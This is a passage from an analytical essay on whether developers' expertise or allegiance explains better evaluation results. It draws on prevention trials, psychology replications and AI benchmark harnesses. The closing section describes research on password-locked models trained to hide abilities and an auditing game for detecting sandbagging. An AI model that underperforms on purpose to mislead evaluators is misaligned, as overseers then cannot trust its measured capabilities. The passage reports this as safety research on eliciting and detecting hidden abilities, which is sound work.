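Olds lists other differences that could matter as much as bias. The later trial may involve different families or a less supportive organisation, and its comparison group may have access to better services than people had when the developer ran the first trial. Because developers nearly always run the first trial, the effects of these differences are easy to mistake for an effect of the later evaluators' independence.

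He also warns that an independent test can come too early, when developers are still working out who the programme suits and how to train its staff. A negative result at that stage could end a programme that might eventually have worked. He opposes strictly separating developers from evaluators, although Eisner had not proposed this. He argues that few researchers would spend decades on a programme if they could not find out whether it worked, and that outsiders would waste time relearning what the first team already knew.

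Olds was speaking from experience and on behalf of developers like himself. He developed the Nurse–Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit low-income mothers during pregnancy and after the birth. His team began its first trial in Elmira, New York, in 1977 and later ran two more, in Memphis and Denver. Raising the $7 million for the first phase of the Memphis trial took four years and nine funders. Half the nurses quit during that trial for better-paid jobs. His team turned down an early government invitation to spread a diluted version of the programme. He advises developers not to profit personally from marketing their programmes.

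By 2009 the programme was running in 350 American counties. Olds agreed that it needed an independent American evaluation but wrote that "the question is when", because his team was still improving the system for copying it to new places. For other countries he recommended that an independent local team run a large randomised trial before any wide investment. His argument about timing is persuasive for a programme in its first few years, but much less so for one that hundreds of counties already use, because their residents receive the programme as it is now.

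### Can independent evaluators be biased too?

Sherman and Strang accept that bias is possible but object that Eisner looked for it in only one direction. An independent evaluator may see the programme as an opponent, or expect a negative result to attract more attention. Developers' evaluations could therefore show better results partly because outsiders were too harsh. Other independent evaluators may favour the programme because they depend on the agency that runs it for their next contract.

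Sherman and Strang's main example is an experiment on police patrols in Kansas City in the 1970s. The evaluators concluded that the amount of patrolling made no difference to crime, and the finding became famous. According to Sherman and Strang, the data showed a substantial difference in robberies, but with only 15 patrol areas it was not statistically significant. A later trial with 110 high-crime locations reached the opposite conclusion. Sherman co-authored that study, so he was not a neutral judge of the earlier one. The statistical criticism is still sound, but it doesn't show that the evaluators wanted the answer they got.

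Sherman and Strang propose a checklist for this kind of bias. The checklist includes failing to report how large an effect the trial could have detected, delaying the publication of good results, and counting only whether people reoffend. Counting only whether people reoffend can hide a real benefit, because someone who would have committed 10 offences and instead commits two still counts as a reoffender.

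They also suggest that cause and effect may run the other way, with developers drawn to sites where they can already tell that the local staff are competent. Such a site would produce good results even if the developer contributed nothing, and a less capable site might do poorly however skilled the developer was.

They are less convincing when they doubt that an ideological commitment could count as a conflict of interest. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had suggested that researchers' preferences for different treatments would bias results. But psychotherapy researchers had been discussing this since 1975, and Eisner's paper cites the 1999 review by Luborsky and colleagues.

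### Twelve trials of restorative justice

Sherman and Strang offer their own work on restorative justice conferences as a counterexample to Eisner's four programmes. In these conferences, offenders typically meet their victims to discuss the harm and agree on how to repair it. Sherman and Strang had designed or directed 12 randomised trials. They analysed the four in Canberra themselves, and independent teams analysed the seven in the UK and the one in Indianapolis.

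In Canberra, reconvictions after conferences were nearly 50 per cent higher for drink-driving and for young people's property crime, but 30 per cent lower for shoplifting and 52 per cent lower for youth violence. The average effect across the four was zero. Reconvictions fell by 0.19 standard deviations across the eight trials that independent teams analysed. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two sets is only just significant, but its direction is opposite to what the cynical view predicts.

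The comparison is more informative when it separates the people who oversaw delivery from those who analysed the results. The British figure below is the weighted average of the seven trials' results, and negative numbers mean fewer reconvictions.

| Trials | Who oversaw delivery | Who analysed the results | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (4) | Sherman, Strang and colleagues | Sherman and Strang | 0.00 | −0.16 to 0.16 |
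| UK (7) | Sherman and Strang | Shapland's team | −0.18 | −0.32 to −0.04 |
| Indianapolis (1) | McGarrell's team | McGarrell's team | −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.06 |

The British trials are close to ideal for testing the high fidelity view, because the developers could improve the delivery but did not control the analysis. Their good results show that a programme can do well even when its developers don't control the analysis. But the developers also worked hard on delivery in Canberra, where they trained the police and pressed officers to refer cases, and they found no average benefit. The Indianapolis trial did about as well as the British ones after Sherman had handed it over. The pattern of results doesn't match the developers' involvement in either delivery or analysis.

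The British analysis was not wholly independent either. The government asked the developers to comment on a draft of the final report, and Sherman told Shapland that measuring only whether people reoffended was biased against the programme. He recommended adding the number of reconvictions, with a chart combining all seven trials. Shapland agreed, and the added analysis showed a significant 27 per cent reduction in reconvictions. Sherman's reasoning was good, but he made the recommendation after seeing a draft, and a cynic would call that a developer influencing the choice of outcome. To their credit, Sherman and Strang describe the exchange openly and note that published reports almost never include such details.

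It is also unclear whether they were the developers in Canberra. At the time, they considered themselves independent evaluators of a programme based on the criminologist John Braithwaite's ideas about shaming and reintegration. They now suggest classifying themselves as developers because they became so involved in delivering the programme. If a reviewer classified them as independent, the counterexample would disappear. They use this uncertainty to argue that nobody can reliably code trials by who the developer was. This is a fair criticism of Eisner's proposal, but it also weakens their own comparison.

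Sherman and Strang acknowledge other differences between the sites. Canberra had frequent changes of police leadership, while delivery elsewhere was more stable and competent. Some conferences replaced prosecution, while others were added to it. In Canberra, the arrest rate of Aboriginal offenders assigned to conferences rose by more than 300 per cent, with no such rise among those who went to court. Sherman and Strang found this by checking for harm in their own programme, and they say none of the independent evaluators reported attempting a similar test by race. Developers can therefore examine their own programme more critically than outside evaluators do, although we cannot tell from one self-selected example how often this happens.

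### Police programmes and close involvement

Welsh, Braga and Hollis-Peel (2012), in *Can Disciplined Passion Overcome the Cynical View?*, looked for the developer effect in policing. They took 42 experiments and quasi-experiments from reviews of four strategies, including concentrating patrols on "hot spots" of crime. For each study they coded how far the evaluator had helped to design the strategy, monitored its implementation and dealt with problems. Studies whose evaluators were more involved did not report larger effects. The team concluded that the results did not support the cynical view, and that researchers' involvement might be necessary for a police experiment to succeed.

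The first conclusion is reasonable for these studies, but the result also counts against the high fidelity view. If involvement improves implementation and better implementation improves results, the more involved evaluators should have reported larger effects too. Perhaps they did improve the programmes but were most involved where things were going wrong. A researcher who rescues a failing project scores highly for involvement, but the project may still do only as well as one that never needed help. This would hide a benefit of expertise, and could hide some bias as well.

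Braga, one of the authors, had written a review of hot-spots policing and led two of the evaluations covered by the four reviews. Like some of the psychotherapy meta-analysts, he was therefore partly reviewing his own work.

Involvement is also different from having a stake in the result. A criminologist can spend months helping a police department run its patrols without owning the strategy or caring much whether it works. The owner of a licensed programme may never visit the schools that use it but still lose income if it fails. Sherman and Strang think licensed programmes are a minority of what criminologists test. The null result from policing is therefore weak evidence about the developers who worried Eisner most, those with a product to sell.

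## Replication experiments with and without the original authors' help

In the prevention trials, the independent teams usually worked with different staff and participants than the developers had, and either change could have weakened the results. Laboratory psychologists can keep more conditions constant. When another team repeats an experiment and finds no effect, the original authors often reply that the replicators lacked skill or missed an important detail. Three projects have tested this version of the expertise explanation. Two varied whether the original authors or other experts helped design the replication, and the third varied who ran the sessions.

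### Ten experiments whose authors had objected

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) revisited some of the failed replications from the Reproducibility Project, which had tried to repeat 100 published psychology studies. That project's teams had asked the original authors to comment on their plans. In 11 cases the original authors raised concerns that the final design did not resolve, and only one of those 11 replications succeeded. Gilbert and other critics later cited the unresolved concerns as a likely reason for the failures. The original authors had raised them before anyone collected data, so the disappointing results could not have prompted them.

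Many Labs 5 reran 10 of the 11 studies, testing each with both the earlier protocol and a version revised in response to expert reviewers, many of whom had done the original research. One revision, to a study of young children, replaced caterpillars with frogs as the comparison pictures. Another replaced paid online workers with undergraduates at elite universities, because the original authors thought the online workers might be distracted or find the scenarios less relevant to them.

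The project tested 13,955 people at 59 sites. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 under the earlier protocols and 0.05 under the revised ones. For two equal-sized groups, this means the difference between them fell from about 0.8 standard deviations to about 0.1. Depending on the analysis, the revised protocols increased the correlation by an average of 0.002 or 0.014, and the confidence intervals excluded an average improvement of more than 0.05.

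Two of the 10 revised protocols produced statistically significant effects, while none of the earlier protocols did. But the revised protocol did significantly better in only one of those two studies, with a correlation of 0.09 against 0.02. In a study of racial attitudes, the revised protocol did significantly worse, with a correlation of −0.16 against 0.05. Americans followed the revised protocol in that study and Italians followed the earlier one, so the samples may have differed in ways the reviewers did not intend.

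Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of these averages. If an original finding was a false positive, experts and novices will both find no effect, so comparing them can't show whether expertise matters. When the team combined all the data, including the original studies, four of the 10 findings were still statistically significant. These four are the most promising places to look for a benefit from expert advice.

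| Finding | Original correlation | Earlier protocol | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting people towards action or inaction changes what they do next | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Eye movements during scenarios about affirmative action | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| People are readier to reconcile when their psychological needs are restored | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Negotiators make more generous offers to happy partners than to angry ones | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

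Across these four, the average correlation was about 0.07 under the earlier protocols and 0.14 under the revised ones. For the other six findings, both averages were within 0.02 of zero. Expert advice may therefore have doubled the effect in cases where one exists. This is weak evidence, because the four findings were picked after the results were known, and the largest gain depends on only 119 people who followed the revised negotiation protocol. Even if the gain is real, the average correlation under the revised protocols was less than half the original average of 0.32.

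Other psychologists did not expect the revisions to help much. Before the results came in, 31 researchers traded contracts that paid out if a replication succeeded. The prices implied an average chance of success of 29 per cent for the earlier protocols and 30 per cent for the revised ones. Both estimates were too high, since none of the earlier protocols and only two of the 10 revised ones succeeded. The prices also had almost no correlation with which replications succeeded.

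The replicators had an allegiance of their own. Nosek, one of the two organisers, ran the Center for Open Science, which promotes reproducible research, and he had already published a reply to Gilbert's criticism. Gilbert would have been right if the revised protocols had restored the original effects. The project had some protection against bias from this allegiance. A journal editor settled disagreements about whether an expert's request was feasible, and Nosek helped draft the report before he knew any results.

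### Reminders of death

In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested the value of the original authors' advice by replicating one experiment. Greenberg and colleagues had reported in 1994 that people reminded of their own death defend their culture's worldview more strongly, as terror management theory predicts. In the replication, some laboratories used a procedure that the original authors had advised on, while others designed their own.

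Across 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants, reminding people of death increased their defence of their worldview by 0.07 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). The team could not replicate the original finding with or without the original authors' involvement, so it said the experiment could not show whether that involvement helps.

That is correct if the question is whether expertise helps in general. But the experiment bears on a narrower claim, that this finding fails to replicate because replicators don't consult the people who know how to produce it. These replicators consulted them, and the effect still didn't appear. Either the advice left out something essential, or the effect is nonexistent or much smaller than the theory's supporters believe.

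The result led to a dispute over which participants and laboratories the analysis should have included. Expertise can inform this choice, since someone who knows the theory well may have good reasons to expect the effect only in certain people. But the choice also lets the analyst favour one side, particularly once the results are known. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, describes a paper in which Haaf and colleagues addressed this problem by running the analysis many times, varying the studies and participants included and the prior assumptions about the size of the effect. Most versions produced evidence against the effect. The failure therefore probably did not depend on one contestable rule about whom to include, although a critic could still argue that the correct versions were in the minority.

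Another team reports a similar failure in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, with 101 participants in Norway and 784 in the United States. This makes it less likely that Many Labs 4 failed because of something peculiar to its procedure.

### A sceptic and a proponent in the same laboratory

In both Many Labs projects, the experts gave advice and other people ran the sessions, but Marilyn Schlitz and Richard Wiseman ran their sessions themselves. Each had previously tested whether people can sense that an unseen person is staring at them. Schlitz, a proponent of psychic ability, had found evidence that they can, and Wiseman, a sceptic, had found none. *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* (Wiseman and Schlitz, 2005; first published in 1997) describes how they tried to find out why their results differed.

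They worked in Wiseman's laboratory at the University of Hertfordshire in October 1995, with the same equipment, the same written procedure and the same pool of participants, mostly students. Each participant sat alone with electrodes on two fingers to record the skin's electrical activity, which changes when a person is aroused. The experimenter, in a room about 20 metres away, stared at the participant's image on a video monitor in half of the 32 trials and looked away in the other half. Each trial lasted 30 seconds.

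Schlitz and Wiseman each tested 16 people. Schlitz's participants were significantly more aroused when she was staring (p = .04), while Wiseman's showed no significant difference (p = .64). The difference between the two groups was not significant (p = .17), so these results don't establish that the experimenter mattered. With 16 people in each group, the groups had to differ by about 0.7 standard deviations to reach significance. The experimenters also didn't assign participants at random. Most went to whichever experimenter was free, and a few friends and colleagues went to one chosen in advance.

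Wiseman and Schlitz repeated the experiment at Schlitz's laboratory in California. According to the article *Richard Wiseman* in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, Schlitz again found an effect (p = .05) and Wiseman again got chance results. The repeated pattern makes a difference between them more believable, though both of Schlitz's results were close to the usual threshold for significance.

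Caroline Watt then interviewed Schlitz and Wiseman about what they had done. In *Stillschweigendes Wissen in der Remote Staring-Forschung* (Watt, Wiseman and Schlitz, 2005), a German translation of the interviews, Schlitz says she prayed before sessions, put nervous participants at ease and told them that earlier research suggested the effect was real. She also tried to find out what would provoke each person, such as a fear of snakes. While staring, she moved her hands and spoke the participant's name. Wiseman did nothing to prepare. He described the experiment factually, sometimes adding that it probably sounded strange, and otherwise talked little with most participants. He found the staring extremely boring and soon became passive.

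Both had followed the same procedure. In the terms used for therapists, their adherence was about equal, but a believer in the effect could say that Schlitz was more competent. Her participants did express somewhat more belief in psychic ability on a questionnaire during the session (p = .07), perhaps because of how she had greeted them.

However, the same interviews would be just as useful to someone who thought Schlitz's result was a mistake. A shared procedure controls only what the experimenters wrote down, and each experimenter brings errors as well as skill to the sessions. Wiseman and Schlitz argue that a flaw in the method should have affected both halves of the experiment. This is reasonable for a fault in the shared equipment, but a mistake in how one experimenter ran the sessions would affect only that experimenter's half. They also considered cheating by participants or an experimenter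 and thought it unlikely, but they had not designed the experiment to make fraud by an experimenter impossible.

Showing that Schlitz was more skilled would require a measure of skill that does not depend on whether she got the effect. Nobody has such a measure for staring experiments, because nobody has established that there is anything to be skilled at. Readers will therefore judge mostly by what they already believed. Those who think that nobody can sense an unseen stare will attribute the difference to chance or error. In psychotherapy, there is independent evidence that treatment helps patients, so skill is a more plausible explanation when one team does better than another, though it still needs evidence beyond the better result.

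In the third joint experiment, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Marilyn Schlitz*, one experimenter welcomed the participant and the other did the staring. If Schlitz's advantage came from her manner with people, the effect should have appeared when she welcomed participants. If it came from how she stared, the effect should have appeared when she did the staring.

Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues (2006) report in *Of two minds* that the experiment found no effect and so failed to repeat the earlier pattern. They suggest that either something about the new study disrupted a genuine psychic effect, or the first two results came from chance or undetected flaws. The second explanation seems much more likely, given how weak the first two results were. The first cannot be ruled out, but a believer could use it to explain away any failure.

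### From short tasks to months of therapy

Ebersole and colleagues limit their conclusion to expertise "that can be communicated through peer review". A reviewer can specify the pictures, the participants and the screen size, but much of a therapist's skill is harder to write down. A therapist may learn from a manual how to challenge a gloomy belief, but not how to respond to what a particular patient says in the ninth week, or whether to challenge her that day. The inventor of a therapy passes on this kind of judgement through months of supervision. The Many Labs experiments tested something more like an inventor's comments on another team's plans, so their results are fairly good evidence about the value of design advice for short tasks, but weak evidence about the value of supervision in therapy.

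Schlitz and Wiseman's experiments are closer to therapy in this respect, because both experimenters delivered the procedure in person and differed in ways the protocol did not specify. But an experimenter has little time to build a relationship during a session of half-minute trials, and the effect they were studying probably does not exist. The experiments are more useful for showing how much two people can differ while following the same instructions.

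Short tasks also leave less room for allegiance to affect the outcome. A participant who answers questions on a screen may never encounter the experimenter's enthusiasm, whereas a therapist's enthusiasm is part of every session. Skill or bias could therefore still matter in a clinic even if the protocols produce similar results in a laboratory.

The laboratory results should still make readers less willing to attribute a failed replication of a therapy trial to lack of skill. In Many Labs 5, experts identified problems with the replications in advance and the replicators made changes to address them, but the effects were almost never close to their original size. An inventor who blames a failed trial on poor delivery may be right, but she should say what was missing and test whether adding it improves the results.

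A therapy that reliably beats no treatment would suit such a test better than the effects studied in these experiments, because skill would have a real effect to improve. Researchers could randomly assign clinics either the manual alone or the manual and the inventor's supervision, and have outsiders score the patients' progress. If supervision added 0.20 standard deviations, the gap between expert and ordinary therapists in the earlier example, the trial would need about 800 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and more in practice because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

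## How the tester's skill changes an AI model's score

A tester can give the same AI model the same tasks under two sets of conditions, and any difference in its scores too large to be chance must come from the conditions. This comes close to treating the same patients twice, once with the inventor's supervision and once without, which a clinic cannot do.

### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on a set of puzzle games. The games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), come with no instructions, so the player has to explore, infer the goal and plan a series of moves. People can solve all the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, not just on how many games it solves.

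ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. Both harnesses supply all the information needed to solve each game, but they differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, from one request to the next. When the record of the game grows too long, this harness replaces older material with a summary (compaction).

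ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The scores are percentages.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
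| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The usual comparison of 62.7 with 99.9 uses each harness's best setting. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra in the adapter with reasoning off beat Astra in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning by 34 points. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 against about $26,000 for the best Standard run.

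Within the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its working in the notes, which the harness keeps. This is a guess, as ARC Prize does not explain the difference, but it fits the idea that memory was the main obstacle.

ARC Prize ran both tests itself, so selective reporting by OpenAI cannot explain the gap. If ARC Prize had an allegiance, it was arguably to the Standard harness, which it had designed. It had some connection to OpenAI, whose launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, carries praise for the model from ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, but it published the lower score beside the higher one. This is about as close as the evidence comes to separating expertise from allegiance. An outsider applied the developer's knowledge of how to run the model, and the score rose by more than a third of the scale.

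OpenAI had found the problem two months earlier, when it had more reason to want a better result. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company was puzzled that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent, so staff looked through the attempts and found two faults in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

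People tend to check their methods more carefully after a disappointing result, as Lilienfeld and Jones observed about psychological testing, and OpenAI might not have examined a harness that made its model look good. But its motive for looking doesn't make the finding wrong. The same two features made a large difference in ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra.

In Many Labs 5, changes recommended by experts barely moved the average result, whereas here two settings nearly tripled the score. Several of the psychological effects in Many Labs 5 may not have existed, but Sol and Astra clearly had some ability that the first harness was suppressing. OpenAI's knowledge was also easier to pass on than a therapist's judgement, since anyone can switch on a setting once they know it matters.

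### Would the tooling help on other tasks?

A harness can raise a score by letting a model use its ability or by doing part of the task for it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues count a model as having a capability if it shows that capability under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate as a professional would, but could not give it a French–English dictionary.

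By this standard, OpenAI's two features look like elicitation. The adapter preserves the model's own reasoning about the game, and nothing in it is specific to puzzles. OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. They should help on other long tasks where early discoveries matter later, such as tracing a fault through a large program. They should make little difference on questions the model can answer in a single step, because it has nothing to remember.

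Other harnesses have transferred badly to new games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test with Duke University in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game but zero on an unfamiliar game. The first score therefore depended heavily on the people who had built the harness for that game. ARC Prize says this is why it keeps custom harnesses off the official leaderboard.

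Companies other than a model's developer can also build a good harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, using a software kit that gives a model a programmer's basic tools, and says that Nvidia's harness took the same model to 100 per cent. Neither company developed Opus 5, but both had a product to promote, and their scores are directly comparable with ARC Prize's only if they used the same games. The people who set the human baseline also had no such tools, so a model that can write and run its own search programs is doing a somewhat different task. ARC Prize makes this point about its own trial of Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, in which the model built a separate set of tools for each game. It treats the results as the combined performance of the model and the tools.

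Astra's Standard score is for comparing it with other models through one minimal interface. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its approach on these grounds when OpenAI objected in July. The Provider Adapter score shows what Astra can do with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what customers will experience. A safety assessor who wants to know the model's limits also needs this higher score.

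Testing models under identical conditions can be unfair to some of them. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a harness that discards the reasoning may lower their scores more than those of models that rely on it less. In an expertise-based surgical trial, each surgeon performs only the operation she specializes in. The equivalent here would be to run each company's model with that company's adapter. ARC Prize now has categories for both kinds of result, so this comparison may become possible.

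Comparing two models makes no sense when their scores come from different harnesses. TNW found that many news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 in this way, a difference of 92 points. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra, the newer one, led by 55 points. The other 37 came from changing the harness.

### OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3

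A difference between two testers' results is harder to interpret when the model may also have changed. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, released its own result on 18 April 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). Gülen (2025) gave the independent figure as 10 per cent in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

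If OpenAI's figure came from the 180 problems in the benchmark's November 2024 version, o3 solved about 45 of them. Epoch's 10 per cent was about 29 out of 290. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but at least three things besides the tester had changed.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch noted a difference in the sets of problems used. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, wrote that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use and that benchmark results might differ as a result.

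The new problems probably do not explain the whole gap. Epoch had set aside only 10 of the 300 problems in the later version as public examples. If that version included all of the original 180, at least 170 of them were still in the set of 290, and o3 should still have solved at least 35. That would be 12 per cent even if it failed every problem Epoch had added, so the same model with the same computing power would have had to fail nearly all of them to score close to 10 per cent. A weaker or cheaper version of the model seems likely to explain part of the gap.

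OpenAI also had an advantage unrelated to skill. It had seen many of the FrontierMath problems and solutions before it announced o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, though a verbal agreement prohibited it from training on them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems and that Epoch had not communicated clearly enough about the relationship. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

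Even if OpenAI kept to the agreement, it could have used its knowledge of the problems to improve its prompts or its harness. That would make expertise hard to separate from bias, because the same preparation would raise the score on this benchmark but perhaps not on other mathematics. Epoch's lower score does not show that this happened. A better test would run one version of o3, with the same settings, on problems OpenAI had seen and on equally difficult problems it had not.

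Both scores may have been accurate. OpenAI's December score was evidence of what an early version could do with a lot of computing power, and Epoch's was evidence of what the version available to the public in April could do. It was a mistake to treat the first as a forecast of the second. A health service would make a similar mistake if it expected its ordinary therapists to match the results from the clinic of a therapy's inventor.

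### Outsiders who got more from the models

In other cases, the people with the better technique had not built the model. In April 2024, Meta released a set of computer-security tests, described in *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). Models did badly at finding and demonstrating flaws in short programs, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models had a long way to go. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, published much higher scores for some of the same models.

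Google's researchers thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard, because a model had to read a program and give a single answer without writing out any reasoning. Human specialists form a guess, test it and correct it, so Google built a harness called Naptime that let models do the same with a few ordinary programming tools. It also let them make several separate attempts, and a program checked each one.

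Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's version, so readers can separate the benefit of the tools from the benefit of extra attempts. The table gives scores, out of 1.00, for one of the two categories they tested.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
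| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Meta originally published a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. Allowing 20 attempts with Meta's prompt raised that only to 0.20, so most of the model's improvement came from the harness. Counting the best of 20 attempts is fair here because a program can tell which attempt is right, so anyone using the model could keep trying until one worked. It could be misleading on a task where nobody can tell.

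The harness barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can manage several tools in sequence. Better elicitation therefore helps some models more than others, and a tester who tried Naptime only on a weak model might have concluded that harnesses don't matter. Simpler changes could still help. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when the team added one sentence telling the models what the task required.

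The improvement was smaller in the second category, once Glazunov and Brand had looked closely at the test. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from Meta's published 0.16 to 0.76, but many of the tasks had an easy solution that Meta had not intended, and Google had also introduced a more reliable way of detecting success. With the flaw removed and the same detection method used for both, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime, given 20 attempts. This gain of 0.23 was less than half of the original 0.60. Google's team reported the flaw even though correcting it made its own harness look less impressive.

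Google also tested a competitor's model, GPT-4 Turbo, which got the top score in the first category and came close behind Gemini 1.5 Pro in the corrected version of the second (0.55 against 0.58). Google might have put less effort into GPT-4 Turbo than into its own Gemini models, but the team probably cared more about showing that its harness worked, and a high score for any company's model would show that. A low score reported by a model's rival would be less convincing than this high one, because the rival's lack of effort could explain it.

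The skill that mattered here was knowledge of security research. OpenAI knew GPT-4 Turbo better than Google did, but Google's Glazunov and Brand knew how a specialist does the task. A developer may understand a model's settings and quirks without knowing how to test it well in medicine, law or security. This weakens the analogy with psychotherapy, where the inventor usually knows both the method and the kind of patient it treats.

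Glazunov and Brand thought that AI tools still needed substantial progress before they would affect security specialists' daily work. Unlike in real security research, the tasks always contained a flaw, and the model knew roughly where to look.

### Old models and unreported settings

Google's result raises the question of how often published studies underrate models for similar reasons. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that had evaluated a large language model. They ranked the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and compared each paper's model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

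The median paper was 10.45 points behind. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models a generation apart. This lag was growing by about four points a year.

These figures depend heavily on evaluation dates, which the papers rarely give. Only 18.4 per cent of the full texts stated one, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large. The estimated dates may be too late, which would exaggerate the gap. Alternatively, researchers who record their dates may be more careful and also choose better models. Either way, the typical study was behind, but it is unclear by how much.

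Among papers on models that can reason before answering, 21.2 per cent of full texts and 2.2 per cent of abstracts reported whether reasoning was on or off. The Astra result shows why a reader would want to know this. About half of the abstracts also drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular model. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers used a cheap model with no tools.

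Several small handicaps can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine features of a test each preserve 95 per cent of a model's performance, and the losses are independent, 63 per cent remains. At 90 per cent each, 39 per cent remains. They offer this as an illustration. In practice the losses are unlikely to be independent, because extra attempts, for example, might make up for a poor prompt.

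The audit found that many academic testers used old models and did not report their settings. It did not rerun any of the studies, so it does not show that a better model or more careful elicitation would change their conclusions. Some of the models' limits may have nothing to do with elicitation. The audit also does not show why researchers made these choices. A university team may lack money or access to the newest models, and its published paper would look the same as one from a team that lacked skill or interest in a high score.

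### Experiments with abilities that testers know are there

In an ordinary test, nobody knows a model's true ability, so the tester can't tell how much of it they missed. The experiments on whether people can sense an unseen stare had a similar problem, but AI researchers can get around it. They train a model to perform badly unless its prompt contains an agreed cue, use the cue to confirm that the model still has the ability, and then measure how much of that ability other methods can recover without the cue.

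In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model on programming, mathematics and other tasks unless a cue was present. Further training on good answers usually recovered most of the hidden ability. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough, but multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. When only poor demonstrations were available, the models ended up better than the demonstrator but short of their full ability. Rewarding a model for its better attempts often worked too, if the initial demonstrations were good enough.

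The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators made the exercise more realistic by not telling the testers which models were hiding abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two without training any of the models further. It relied mostly on prompts and on reading the models' answers, and it classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two that hid abilities and wrongly flagged all three that hid nothing.

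The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct demonstration of the task fully recovered the hidden abilities of the model it had missed earlier. The team still missed the other model's abilities because it had no time to set up this training for tasks involving tools, though the researchers later confirmed that it would have worked. The team finished with two correct out of five.

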